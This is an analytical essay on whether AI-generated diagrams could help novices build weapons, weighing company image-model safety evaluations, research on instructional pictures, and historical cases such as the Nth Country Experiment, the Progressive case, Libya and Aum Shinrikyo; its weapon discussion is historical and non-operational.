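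In April, OpenAI set cybersecurity risk aside because image models can't create and execute code in a way that would scale up attacks. By September, it had included cybersecurity and was testing that knowledge through pictures of text, so it was treating the image generator as another way for a model to give written answers.

The pendulum clock illustrates the difference between the two methods. Suppose its escape wheel turns once a minute. A September-style question would ask how many times the wheel turns while the minute hand goes round once. The generator would produce a picture containing some working and the number 60, and the grader would mark it right regardless of how the page looked. An April-style test would ask for an illustrated guide to assembling the clock and have a clockmaker judge it. The guide might not include the number 60. The clockmaker would check whether the wheels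 mesh and sit on the correct side of the plate, and whether the panels are in a workable order.

A generator could answer the question correctly but draw two wheels that don't touch. It could also fail a question that takes a little arithmetic, yet reproduce a familiar assembly drawing almost perfectly because it saw many similar ones in training. The September result measures knowledge expressed in an image, while the April review assessed how well the image worked as instruction, so a low score on the September questions doesn't rule out some good drawings.

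The two cards also apply different standards. The expert in April only had to find some images that might help a novice. The High threshold is stricter, and a model can occasionally produce such images while falling well short of it. The cards are about different models, but they would be consistent even if they were about the same one.

But the September result doesn't show that the newer generator draws worse diagrams. OpenAI advertises Images 2.5 as an improvement in "infographic accuracy and layout", which is roughly the ability that worried the expert. A second expert review would probably have found at least as many accurate images as the first, but OpenAI doesn't report one. The prompts already existed, and comparing the two models would have been useful.

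The September card also leaves out the scores, the names of the evaluations and the number of tasks. A text model's score on the same tasks would have been especially useful, because it would show how much worse a model does when it has to answer in a picture. Some loss seems likely, since language models tend to do better when they can write out their reasoning, and an image has limited room for legible writing. If the product lets a language model work out the content before the drawing begins, a test of the generator's own scratchpad might understate what a user can get. The card doesn't specify whether the tests accounted for this.

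### Google's ratings

Google publishes more numbers for its image generators than OpenAI does, but they measure which images raters prefer, not whether a diagram is accurate enough to follow. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gives the model an Elo rating of 1268 ± 17 for infographics, against 1087 ± 12 for OpenAI's GPT-Image 1. Raters compare outputs from different models, and a model gains points when they prefer its output.

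If Google used the usual Elo scale, the expected share of comparisons that a model wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is its lead in points. A lead of 181 points corresponds to winning about 74% of the time. This is a large margin, but it says nothing about how often either model's infographics are wrong.

If raters cared only about correctness, they would choose the correct infographic when exactly one of the pair was correct and choose at random otherwise. A model would then win 74% of comparisons whether it was right 98% of the time and its rival 50%, or it was right 50% of the time and its rival 2%. Its rating would be the same in both cases, though the difference would matter greatly to anyone deciding whether to trust its diagrams. Real raters also respond to layout and polish, so a model could gain points without becoming more accurate.

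Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (February 2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy, because its infographic category is about factuality. The two cards overlap enough to compare.

| Model | Infographics, November 2025 | Infographics (factuality), February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image with thinking and search | not listed | 1114 ± 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 1268 ± 17 | 1102 ± 13 |
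| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | not listed | 1074 ± 12 |
| GPT-Image 1.5 | not listed | 985 ± 12 |
| GPT-Image 1 | 1087 ± 12 | not listed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 1162 ± 11 | 881 ± 13 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's Elo rating was 281 points lower on one model card than on another from three months earlier, but there is no reason to think its diagrams got worse. Elo ratings depend on which models are in the pool and what the raters are judging, and both had changed. The ratings can't be compared between the two cards, let alone used to work out what share of the diagrams are correct.

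In the February column, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image gains 40 Elo points with thinking and search for text and images turned on, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons against the plain version. The gain is modest, and the share due to search is unknown because Google turned on thinking at the same time. With both on, the model matches Gemini 3 Pro Image to within the margins. Google DeepMind says its Elo ratings are based on human comparisons, but it also mentions an automatic rater for factuality and doesn't make clear what part that rater played in this category.

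The lists of known limitations are more useful than the ratings for judging whether someone could follow a diagram. Both cards give the same list, which includes poor rendering of small text, long paragraphs and full pages, occasional confusion about positions such as left and right, and limits in 3D reasoning and factuality. In the clock drawing, the small text would hold the dimensions, and a mix-up between left and right would put a wheel on the wrong side of the plate. These faults, minor in a poster, are serious in an assembly guide. Google recommends the same models for "intricate diagrams", which is reasonable for a classroom handout that a teacher will check, but a novice working alone has nobody to check the diagram.

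Some of these weaknesses have lasted. Finance.ua's *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1* describes a later Google generator that renders text more accurately than the February model it replaces. By Google's account, it can still misplace objects, and small text in its lower-resolution images is sometimes blurred. Finance.ua gives no frequency for either problem, so it is unclear whether they affect one image in ten or one in a thousand.

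### Google's weapon assessment, and the nuclear gap

None of Google's ratings come from weapon-related drawings. Google built Gemini 3 Pro Image on the language model Gemini 3 Pro, and for weapons risk the image model's card refers to the language model's safety assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red teaming. In the red teaming, experts worked through scenarios stage by stage and compared the model's help with what they could find on the web. The section on these weapons doesn't describe any test of generated images.

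Google found that the model's answers were accurate and occasionally actionable, but generally not new or detailed enough to significantly help an actor with low to medium resources. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks thought that the model might save time for technically trained users, but found that it helped less trained users very little and sometimes hindered them.

The February card reaches the same conclusion less directly. Google built Gemini 3.1 Flash Image on Gemini 3 Flash but assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable model at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached none of the framework's critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google reasoned that the image model would probably perform similarly and was therefore unlikely to reach one either.

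Google's inference is sound enough as an argument about knowledge. If a language model's written answers lack the detail that a novice needs, an image generator built on it is unlikely to draw that detail correctly, and the drawing adds new chances for error. OpenAI tested this directly in September, whereas Google infers it. The inference is weaker for an image model that can search for pictures, because it may have material that the language model lacked in its own tests. An assessment of written answers also can't show whether a good diagram would make the same facts easier to use, and that possibility is the main reason to think images matter at all.

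Google's assessment does cover nuclear weapons. Its red teamers found the answers about them generally accurate and actionable, but with little that wasn't already on the web. Outside testers rated the potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second of four grades, and judged the answers too incomplete to give significant uplift.

In 2023, red teamers asked DALL·E 3 for nuclear material as well as chemical and biological material. OpenAI now tracks three categories of risk (biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), none of which covers nuclear weapons. Its cards for 4o image generation, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 report no nuclear image test. OpenAI's only published finding on the accuracy of nuclear diagrams therefore concerns DALL·E 3, which is three years old and several generations behind.

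An accurate nuclear diagram would probably add little to anyone's chance of building a weapon, because the main obstacle is getting fissile material. OpenAI could therefore reasonably give a low priority to testing the accuracy of such diagrams. The recent system cards report no nuclear finding, but that isn't evidence that current image generators draw these diagrams badly.

### Independent tests on harmless subjects

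Researchers outside the companies have measured accuracy more directly, using subjects that are safe to publish. *GenExam* (2025) tests image generation with tasks modelled on drawing questions in exams such as A-levels and the International Baccalaureate. Each task has strict, explicit requirements for what the picture must show, and its own marking criteria.

This design avoids the main problem with Elo ratings, because a drawing can fail even if it is the best one available. Leading generators, including Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT-Image-1.5, produced drawings whose overall structure looked plausible but whose details were often wrong. This is worse for a novice than an obviously bad drawing, which they would at least know to discard. It also suggests that people who judge generated diagrams at a glance, whether or not they are novices, will tend to overrate them.

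Both of those generators are older than Images 2.0 and 2.5, and image models have improved quickly, so the finding doesn't establish what current ones can do. Google used a subset of GenExam, marked by experts, to evaluate Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. The model card doesn't give the result, which would have been much closer to an error rate than anything else in the card.

*Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) introduces SciDraw-Bench, a benchmark for scientific figures with 32 tasks across eight types of figure and ten disciplines. Software checks the labels in each image against the expected text, an AI model judges whether the content is correct, and rubrics cover the figure's structure and the conventions of the field. Scoring these separately is useful because the errors have different consequences and can occur independently. A misspelt label, for example, can ruin a diagram whose arrows are all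 correct.

It is a small pilot. With 32 tasks, a score of 50% would have a margin of roughly 17 percentage points either way. Each type of figure has only four tasks on average, so a single drawing can move that type's score by 25 points. The scores were still being checked against human judgement, which is important because an AI judge may overlook some of the same errors that AI generators make.

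Results on harmless subjects probably overstate how accurate generators would be on weapons. Textbooks and websites contain many drawings of cells, circuits and pulleys, and a generator trained on thousands of correct examples has a good chance of producing another. Obscure subjects offer fewer examples to learn from, and some of those will be wrong. But test results may also understate how usable a diagram is, because an examiner may deduct marks for faults that wouldn't hinder someone following it. The shortage of examples seems likely to matter more, but no published study compares a generator's accuracy on common and obscure technical subjects. Such a study wouldn't need to involve weapons.

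### Newer generators

OpenAI has released a newer image model than the one it tested in September. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that the November release can turn sequential frames into a short animation and export pictures as SVG, a format that stores shapes as coordinates instead of pixels. Developers can control how much the model plans a scene before drawing it.

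Extra planning might reduce errors in crowded diagrams. The other two features raise the standard a drawing has to meet. An animation must be right in every frame and consistent between frames, so, as with the 20 details, it has many more chances to go wrong. An SVG file gives each line an exact position, which makes a picture look more like an engineering drawing, but the same generator produces those positions, and being exact doesn't make them more likely to be correct.

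Better editing could matter more than either. Mediasat describes more consistent results across successive edits, and OpenAI had already claimed that Images 2.5 keeps more of a picture's details when a user changes part of it. In older generators, correcting one part of a diagram could easily change another. If edits don't change the rest of the diagram, a knowledgeable user can fix its errors one at a time, so the accuracy of the first attempt matters less. A novice who can't see the errors still has to rely on the first attempt.

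## Whether pictures help people carry out unfamiliar physical tasks

Psychologists have used harmless tasks such as origami to test whether accurate pictures help people carry out a task. With such tasks, they can give everyone the same text, add pictures for some, and score what each person makes.

### Paper folding and a kitchen trolley

Novick and Morse (2000), in *Folding a fish, making a mushroom*, had 180 college students make origami objects over three experiments. Some students had only text, some also had a picture of the finished object, and the rest had both of these and a picture of each step.

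In the first two experiments, students who saw only a picture of the finished object folded about as accurately as those with step pictures when the object needed few steps. Step pictures improved accuracy on objects that needed many steps, but students with only the final picture did no better on these than students with no pictures.

Longer tasks also tend to have more hidden folds, so the third experiment varied the number of steps separately from how easily people could work out the steps from the final picture. How easily people could work out the steps mattered more than how many there were. Novick and Morse attribute the results to the load on working memory, since a reader without step pictures has to build a mental model of the half-folded paper from the text.

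This supports Larkin and Simon's idea that a diagram spares the reader some inferences, and shows that the benefit can extend to manual tasks. But origami is close to the best case for pictures because it uses one material and no measured quantities, and almost everything that matters is visible on the paper.

Assembling furniture is a little more demanding. In *Sex Differences in Furniture Assembly Performance*, Wiking, Brattfjell and colleagues (2015) asked 40 men and 40 women to build an IKEA kitchen trolley within 30 minutes. Half had IKEA's step-by-step instructions and half had only a diagram of the finished trolley. In *Are women really better than men at furniture assembly (as IKEA claim)?*, Jarrett (2015) gives the average times and scores, where 10 means a perfectly built trolley.

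| Group | Minutes taken | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, step-by-step instructions | 22.5 | 8.9 |
| Men, final diagram only | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| Women, step-by-step instructions | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| Women, final diagram only | 28.4 | 5.7 |

On average across men and women, the instructions cut the time by about 13% and raised the score from about 6.7 to 8.2. The 30-minute limit may have hidden part of the difference, because it cut off the slowest builders.

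No group worked from text alone, so the experiment can't show that pictures work better than text. It measures what step-by-step guidance adds for someone who already knows what the finished object looks like. People assembled much of the trolley without that guidance, probably because the kit included every part, already cut and drilled.

Participants also took a test of mental rotation, the ability to imagine a shape turning. Those who did poorly on it spent longer with the instructions, perhaps because they relied on the drawings for what others could imagine. This is some evidence against the worry that pictures help beginners least. It isn't strong, because furniture leaflets use few of the conventions that make technical drawings hard to read.

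Other research on instructions is mixed. *IBES*, a paper on a tool that turns videos into assembly instructions, cites earlier work in which combining text with pictures helped especially often in procedural tasks. *Assessment of Cognition and Language Using Alternative Response Modalities* describes pairs of people who learned a testing procedure from written instructions first, a video first, or both at once. Their errors did not differ significantly between the three, though there was a trend towards fewer errors when the video came first or alongside the text.

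### Moving pictures against still ones

Video might help more than still pictures because it shows the movement between one state and the next. In *Instructional animation versus static pictures*, Höffler and Leutner (2007) pooled 76 comparisons from 26 studies and found an average advantage for animation of 0.37 standard deviations (d = 0.37). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the animation group would outscore a random person from the still-picture group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In 53 of the 76 comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant.

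For physical skills, the advantage was much larger, at d = 1.06, which means a random learner from the better-performing group would outscore one from the other group about 77% of the time. This number could easily be misused in an argument about weapons, because it rests on only five comparisons from two studies. In one study, undergraduates learned to bandage a hand, with effects of 0.52 and 0.61. In the other, published in 1973, military recruits learned to take apart a machine gun, with effects between 1.10 and 1.44. The machine gun comparisons had most of the weight in the average. None of the five comparisons included explanatory text, so captions might have narrowed the gap.

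Höffler and Leutner's other results suggest that relevance matters more than realism. Animations that showed the subject being taught had an advantage of 0.40, and decorative ones had none. Video did better than computer animation overall (0.76 against 0.36), but the difference was not significant among visuals that showed the subject. A photorealistic AI-made picture may therefore be no better for teaching than a plain drawing.

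A later meta-analysis, *Gender Imbalance in Instructional Dynamic Versus Static Visualizations* (Castro-Alonso, Wong and colleagues, 2019), found a smaller effect. It included only experiments that assigned people to groups at random. Across 82 comparisons with 5,474 participants, moving pictures had an average advantage of 0.23 standard deviations, which means a person who saw them would outscore a person who saw still pictures about 56% of the time. Twenty-two of the comparisons involved physical manipulation tasks. However, the meta-analysis kept only 46 studies and excluded 48 otherwise suitable ones because they didn't report how many participants were male and female.

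Castro-Alonso and colleagues also warn that many studies make unfair comparisons, for example by giving one group larger or more realistic pictures than the other. Höffler and Leutner discuss an earlier review that found animations did better than still pictures only when they contained more information. Some of the measured advantage of animations may therefore come from their extra content.

Both meta-analyses leave out text-only groups, so they can't show how much pictures add to text. The 0.37 figure measures only the benefit of moving pictures over still ones.

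Even the right effect size would not be enough to calculate how much pictures raise the chance of success, because that also depends on how hard the task is without them. Suppose pictures raise everyone's score on a task by 0.37 standard deviations, and anyone above a pass mark succeeds. If 50% of people passed before, 64% pass now, a gain of 14 percentage points. If only 2% passed before, 4.6% pass now. That gain is under 3 points, but it more than doubles the number of people who succeed.

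### First aid and surgery

Medical training offers a tougher test because people have to perform a physical procedure that either works or doesn't. In *Effectiveness of instructional interventions for hemorrhage control readiness for laypersons*, Goralnick, Chaudhary and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial in which 465 people at a sports stadium in Massachusetts had to apply a tourniquet in a simulated emergency. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial's flashcards combined diagrams with text, and its audio kit combined diagrams with spoken instructions.

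Among people given no help, 16% applied the tourniquet correctly, compared with 19.6% of those given flashcards and 23% of those given the audio kit. Neither aid was significantly better than no help. Among people who took an in-person course with hands-on practice, 88% applied it correctly.

The flashcards, which combined text and diagrams, added about 3 points, and the diagrams alone probably contributed no more than that. Given the size of the groups, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about 7 points worse to 13 points better. More than half of the people with flashcards or audio kits didn't use them as intended, so the trial partly measured whether people stop to follow instructions in a simulated emergency. Someone with weeks to prepare would be more likely to read the instructions.

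Printed instructions did better in a wider set of trials. Bordonaro, Negro and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of publicly accessible tourniquets*, reviewed ten trials with 1,869 laypeople. For the most common type of tourniquet, success rates were 16–20% with no help and 22–70% with aids such as instruction cards and audio prompts. Groups that had a video or a web lesson reached 50% and 75%, and groups that took a formal course reached 88% and 92%.

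The ranking is believable, but the gaps between the figures are not good estimates of how much each kind of help adds. The trials used different manikins and measured success in different ways, and three of the ten had a high risk of bias. The wide range for cards and other aids suggests that the quality of the instructions, or people's willingness to use them, matters a great deal.

Studies of surgical training also favour video. *Learning Surgical Skills Through Video-Based Education*, a systematic review, found a positive effect in 17 of 22 studies, but they were of middling quality and too different from one another to pool, so the count doesn't show how large the effect is. Surgeons also train with video-based coaching, in which an expert gives feedback on recordings of the trainee's own work, so its results can't be credited to the pictures alone. Anderson, Gillanders and colleagues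 (2025), in *Video Killed the Radio Star*, found 15 randomised trials of coaching with only 382 participants in total, or about 25 per trial.

Novices can get much faster at a task by practising without a teacher. In *An algorithmic approach to determine expertise development using object-related gaze pattern sequences*, one group of novices averaged 160 seconds on their first attempt at an assembly task, 110 on their second and 86 on their eighth. The experts averaged 84 seconds on their eighth. A single repetition therefore cut the novices' time by 31%, compared with the 13% that step-by-step instructions saved on the trolley. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but like the tourniquet trial it suggests that hands-on practice helps much more than a better document, as sceptics who stress tacit knowledge would expect.

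### What a picture can do for a bookcase

Pictures can help people orient parts correctly, as when they assemble a flat-pack bookcase. Suppose each side panel has a groove on its inner face, near the back edge, to hold a thin back board. A builder can stand the panel up in four ways, because either face can point inwards and either end can be at the top. Only one puts the groove in the right place. Written instructions have to specify the face and the edge, and the builder has to remember both while turning a heavy board. With a drawing, the builder can match the panel to the picture.

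Health professionals use pictures in much the same way. *Designing for Knowledge Generalization in Medical Device Instructions Among Health Care Professionals* describes people assembling a device with many lengths of tubing. They used line diagrams to identify the parts and connections, then photographs to check position, orientation and appearance.

The order of work matters too, because the back board has to slide into its grooves before the top goes on. A picture of the finished bookcase from the front hides the grooves, so a builder with only that picture could easily fit the top too early. Novick and Morse's students gained little from a final picture on this kind of task. Step drawings would prevent the mistake, but so would the sentence "slide in the back board before fitting the top".

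Pictures also let people check their work as they go. In *Conceptual Transformation and Cognitive Processes in Origami Paper Folding*, participants thought aloud while folding and compared their paper with the pictures to judge their progress. A builder can likewise see from a picture that a shelf's unfinished edge is wrongly facing the room, and turn the shelf round before adding anything else.

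Pictures help little with other parts of the job. The builder can get the number of screws from a drawing labelled "16", but that label is text. Glue that has to set overnight looks the same after ten minutes as it does in the morning, so a picture of the joint doesn't show when it is ready. A screw in chipboard should be firm, but one turn too many strips the hole, and people learn by feel when to stop.

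Pictures are also of little help in explaining failures. If the finished bookcase leans, a picture of an upright one can confirm that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a loose fitting, an uneven floor or a back board that has slipped out of its groove.

### From furniture to weapons

These effect sizes don't transfer directly to weapons. The harmless tasks take minutes, mistakes have almost no consequences, and everyone starts with the right materials. Some of these differences would make the effect of pictures larger for weapons, and others would make it smaller.

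Several differences suggest that pictures would help less with weapons than with origami or furniture. The people who drew the trolley's instructions knew how it went together, whereas an AI-made diagram may be wrong in ways that a novice can't see. A builder who checks their work against a wrong picture may undo a correct step that someone working from text would have left alone. This is probably the most important difference for AI-made images, and the experiments don't test it.

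Success was also easy to see in these tasks, since an origami fish looks like a fish and a badly built trolley wobbles. When the property that matters is invisible, a good result may look the same as a bad one, so even an accurate picture is much less useful for checking the work.

The researchers also gave participants their materials, whereas someone trying to build a weapon could fail for lack of materials, however good the picture is. The text-only groups in the origami experiments had no pictures at all, so the results probably overstate how much a new AI-made picture would help someone who can already find pictures on the web.

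Other differences could make pictures more useful. Making a weapon takes longer than folding a fish, and step pictures helped most when people couldn't work out the steps from the final picture. Kits also make text look more effective than it would be in less structured work, because readers can catch some of their misunderstandings when the parts don't fit. A determined person would study the instructions more carefully than people handed a flashcard in a stadium.

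A picture can add less when people are able to correct their mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone completes a step 50% of the time from text and 70% of the time with a picture. With one attempt, the picture adds 20 percentage points. If the person can see whether the step worked and try up to three times, the chances rise to 87.5% and 97.3%, so the picture adds only about 10 points, assuming that each attempt is independent and nobody learns from failing. Experiments that let people fix their mistakes can therefore understate the value of a picture in work where the first mistake is final.

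When a step is very hard, a picture helps a novice more if they can try again. If the chance of success on each attempt is 5% with text and 7% with a picture, the picture adds 2 percentage points on one attempt and about 5 over three. But there may be few chances to try again when the work is dangerous and materials are scarce.

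## What drawings have contributed to past weapon programmes

Some people who tried to make weapons had detailed design information. Historians and inspectors know a good deal about what stopped them but much less about what the drawings contributed, because drawings usually came with text, equipment or advisers.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. The US government wanted to know how hard this would be for the "Nth country", meaning the next one to try. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the laboratory wanted "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons". Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

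The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US records, reports that the physicists could use published literature and unclassified computing support but could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. The laboratory's managers wanted to prevent informal help, and worried that the physicists might learn something from a raised eyebrow that they would not learn from a document.

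Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after three person-years of work. It apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to make the device. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told him it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. This second-hand account can't be checked against the report's conclusions, because the US Department of Energy has blacked them out, along with much of a critique by two reviewers. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubt the physicists' confidence in their design.

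Even if the design was sound, the physicists had only designed a bomb on paper. An appendix to their report put the cost of a plutonium plant at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run it with several hundred staff. Assuming 300 staff, the three person-years of design work equal 1% of the plant's labour in a single year. In *Weekly Document 8* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the material, making the parts and surviving the work. A stolen blueprint would therefore have saved the Nth country very little labour. It might have saved more time, but only if the country would otherwise have waited for a design before building the plant.

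The experiment is weaker evidence about pictures than it seems. The physicists worked out a design that a workshop could use from published physics, so on Larkin and Simon's account they are among the people who gain least from a ready-made diagram. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A weaker team might have gained more from seeing a finished design, but it would also have had more trouble building the weapon. The Department of Energy withheld the list of publications the physicists used, so outsiders can't check how much they relied on illustrations.

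Frank accepted that a stolen official set of blueprints "might indeed convey some basic facts", but said most technical people would find knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. He had designed weapons himself, so he was well placed to judge. However, the experiment didn't test his view, because nobody gave a second team the blueprints to see how much faster it would work.

### The Progressive case

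In March 1979, the US government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the freelance writer Howard Morland. EBSCO reports that experts agreed the article was accurate but disagreed about whether it could harm the United States. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information in public sources. The government replied that some of it had never appeared in print, and that scattered public facts could become dangerous when combined.

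Judge Robert Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He concluded that the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country move faster by sparing it some dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary point about chain reactions out of their equation, and no other physicist noticed for about a year.

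The year lost in this example shows how valuable information can be, but it is weak evidence for the value of drawings, because a colleague could have corrected the mistake in a sentence. The dispute over Morland's article was also largely about words. *The United States vs. The Progressive* quotes an affidavit that places the basic "secret" of the hydrogen bomb in two passages the government wanted to cut. Those passages came to eleven lines of manuscript.

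Warren did mention one photograph that revealed something officials had kept out of the text. The British physicist G. I. Taylor used it, as printed in Life magazine, to work out the power of the first nuclear explosion. But Taylor was one of the world's leading experts on fluids and shock waves, and most of the magazine's readers would not have learned this from the photograph. He also learned only how powerful the bomb was, which is far less than he would have needed to know to build one.

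According to Macmillan, other publications ran their own hydrogen-bomb articles during the appeals, and the government eventually dropped the case, ending the injunction. Morland's article appeared in November 1979. *The Secret That Exploded*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, reports that independent experts argued the article contained no secret.

Nobody can tell whether publishing the article helped any weapon programme, because a government that found it useful would have had no reason to say so. Warren observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and treated this as a sign that the information was hard to get. The difficulty of building the necessary industry, which his ruling also accepted, could equally explain the small number.

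### Libya's drawings

Libya owned drawings of a nuclear weapon. In late 2001 or early 2002, it received documents on weapon design and manufacture from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Fox News' *Libya Gives U.N. Drawings of Nuclear Weapon* quotes the IAEA's spokesman confirming that the agency had the drawings under seal.

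The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that inspectors found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon. They judged that it lacked the capability to design or manufacture the components. Libya also had no complete means of producing fissile material.

Libya may never have tried to use the drawings, so its case is poor evidence of whether they were useful. According to an earlier IAEA report, Libya said it took no steps to assess whether the documents were credible or to explore their practical use. The agency called Libya's account "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses only when it lacks the information to confirm what a state has told it.

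Libya's centrifuges, which enrich uranium, are more informative because Libya did try to make them work. A foreign expert helped its technicians from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working machine. In January 1991, Khan's network supplied some design documents and components, and Libya set up a committee to evaluate the drawings. Libya said it completed its first successful test of a single centrifuge by October 2000, about three years after the network sent 20 assembled machines.

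Libya failed with drawings, parts and an adviser, then got results after it received finished machines. This fits the sceptics' view, but a UN embargo in 1992 disrupted the 1991 deal, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Nobody can say how much of the nine-year delay came from the limits of the drawings and how much from the missing equipment.

Drawings can also disappoint a buyer by leaving out essential parts. In the 1980s, Libya obtained microfiches with designs for four nuclear facilities, none of which it built. The IAEA found the designs very detailed, but they left out the core and sensitive parts of the projects, and the numbering of the storage boxes suggested that other boxes were missing. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that the design engineers knew only that the work was secret and that the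 facilities were for a "hot and dry climate". They never learned who the client was, so Libya probably couldn't have asked them questions about the designs.

The weapon drawings also allow a rough comparison between Libya and Pakistan. Diplomats told the Taipei Times (2004) that the drawings probably originated in China and that Pakistan had sold them. If they were right, both countries had the same drawings, so the drawings can't explain why Pakistan succeeded in building nuclear weapons, which it tested in 1998, and Libya didn't. They may still have saved Pakistan a good deal of work, because it had the fissile material and the engineers to use them.

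### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to make both chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) attributes 20 deaths and thousands of illnesses to its two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But its several biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody.

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. But the head had no practical experience with bacteria, which require different skills from viruses.

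Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), thinks this explains much of the difference. Growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", he said, whereas a suitably trained chemist can "follow the recipe". The cult could also get the equipment and materials for its chemical work. If he is right, documents were most useful to people who already had the training to follow them and so had little need of pictures. The members working with bacteria would have lacked hands-on skill, which pictures convey badly.

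That is the most natural reading, but the biological programme had so many problems that it can't show how much any one of them mattered. Bleek's best guess is that the cult never obtained a harmful organism, and he expects it would have struggled at every later stage even if it had. As in the five-step example, perfect illustrations of one step make almost no difference when several other steps are close to impossible, though they might greatly help a group with only one weak step.

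The cult was also badly run. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) attributes its engineering troubles to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. According to CNAS, senior members exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, and police activity led the group to shelve its weapons work several times. Bleek concludes that the cult's failures owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept.

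Most of this detail comes from the cult's former leaders, whom Danzig's team interviewed and wrote to (CNAS, 2011). Some were in prison or on death row, and they were recalling work from well over a decade earlier. They may remember accidents, such as a man falling into a fermenting tank, better than which documents they had at hand.

### Militants' manuals

Militant groups have circulated illustrated and video manuals for years, mostly about conventional weapons. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), the political scientist Michael Kenney argues that such material can teach abstract technical knowledge but is a poor substitute for practice. He argues that militants get practical knowledge, which he calls mētis, from doing the work and from contact with experienced people. In his view, many would-be attackers who trained themselves from online material made basic mistakes because they lacked it.

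In *The Internet: A Virtual Training Camp?* (2008), Anne Stenersen, a Norwegian researcher on militant groups, found a great deal of training material online but few organised efforts by al-Qaeda to train people with it. She described the internet as a "resource bank" that sympathisers used on their own. Manuals used this way don't provide a teacher to watch beginners and correct their mistakes.

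Manuals may still help in some cases. Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, told investigators that he and his brother had learned from an illustrated article in an al-Qaeda magazine. Prosecutors suspected that somebody had helped the brothers. If Tsarnaev was telling the truth, an illustrated guide was enough for a crude conventional weapon, which refutes the claim that instructions are useless without a teacher. The case isn't strong evidence about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which are far harder to make.

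Kenney's argument applies to both text and pictures, although a video can at least show somebody doing the work. He compares online instruction with experience, not illustrated manuals with plain ones. His research therefore supports the view that practice matters more than documents, but it doesn't establish whether a militant with a video does better than one with the same instructions in writing.

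### Drawings in secrecy and export law

US law controls weapon information in any format. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data, its category of nuclear secrets, as "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, as well as certain data on nuclear material and energy. Its section on disclosure lists sketches, photographs, plans and models along with documents and notes. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern exports of military technology, list blueprints, drawings and photographs as technical data alongside written instructions. These regulations and the Commerce Department's rules for civilian technology with military uses also cover technical information that a foreigner learns by inspecting equipment.

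These lists may include drawings simply because a law restricting only written descriptions would be easy to evade, since anyone could put the same information in a sketch. Lawmakers had good reason to cover every format even if they believed drawings added nothing to text, so the lists don't necessarily show that the government considers drawings especially dangerous. A similar argument supports screening image generators, because they can write forbidden instructions into a picture.

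The law also applies before anyone has assessed whether a particular drawing would help. Under the Atomic Energy Act, weapon design information is classified from the moment someone creates it. The Nth Country physicists were therefore producing classified documents as they worked, and needed security clearances to handle them, regardless of how good their design was.

Warren's decision in the Progressive case rested on caution too. He wrote that the article "could possibly" speed up another country's programme, and he gave great weight to the "disparity of risk": wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which people could later restore, while wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear war. A judge can reasonably act on that argument with only a rough idea of the probabilities, so his decision doesn't measure how much the article would have helped.

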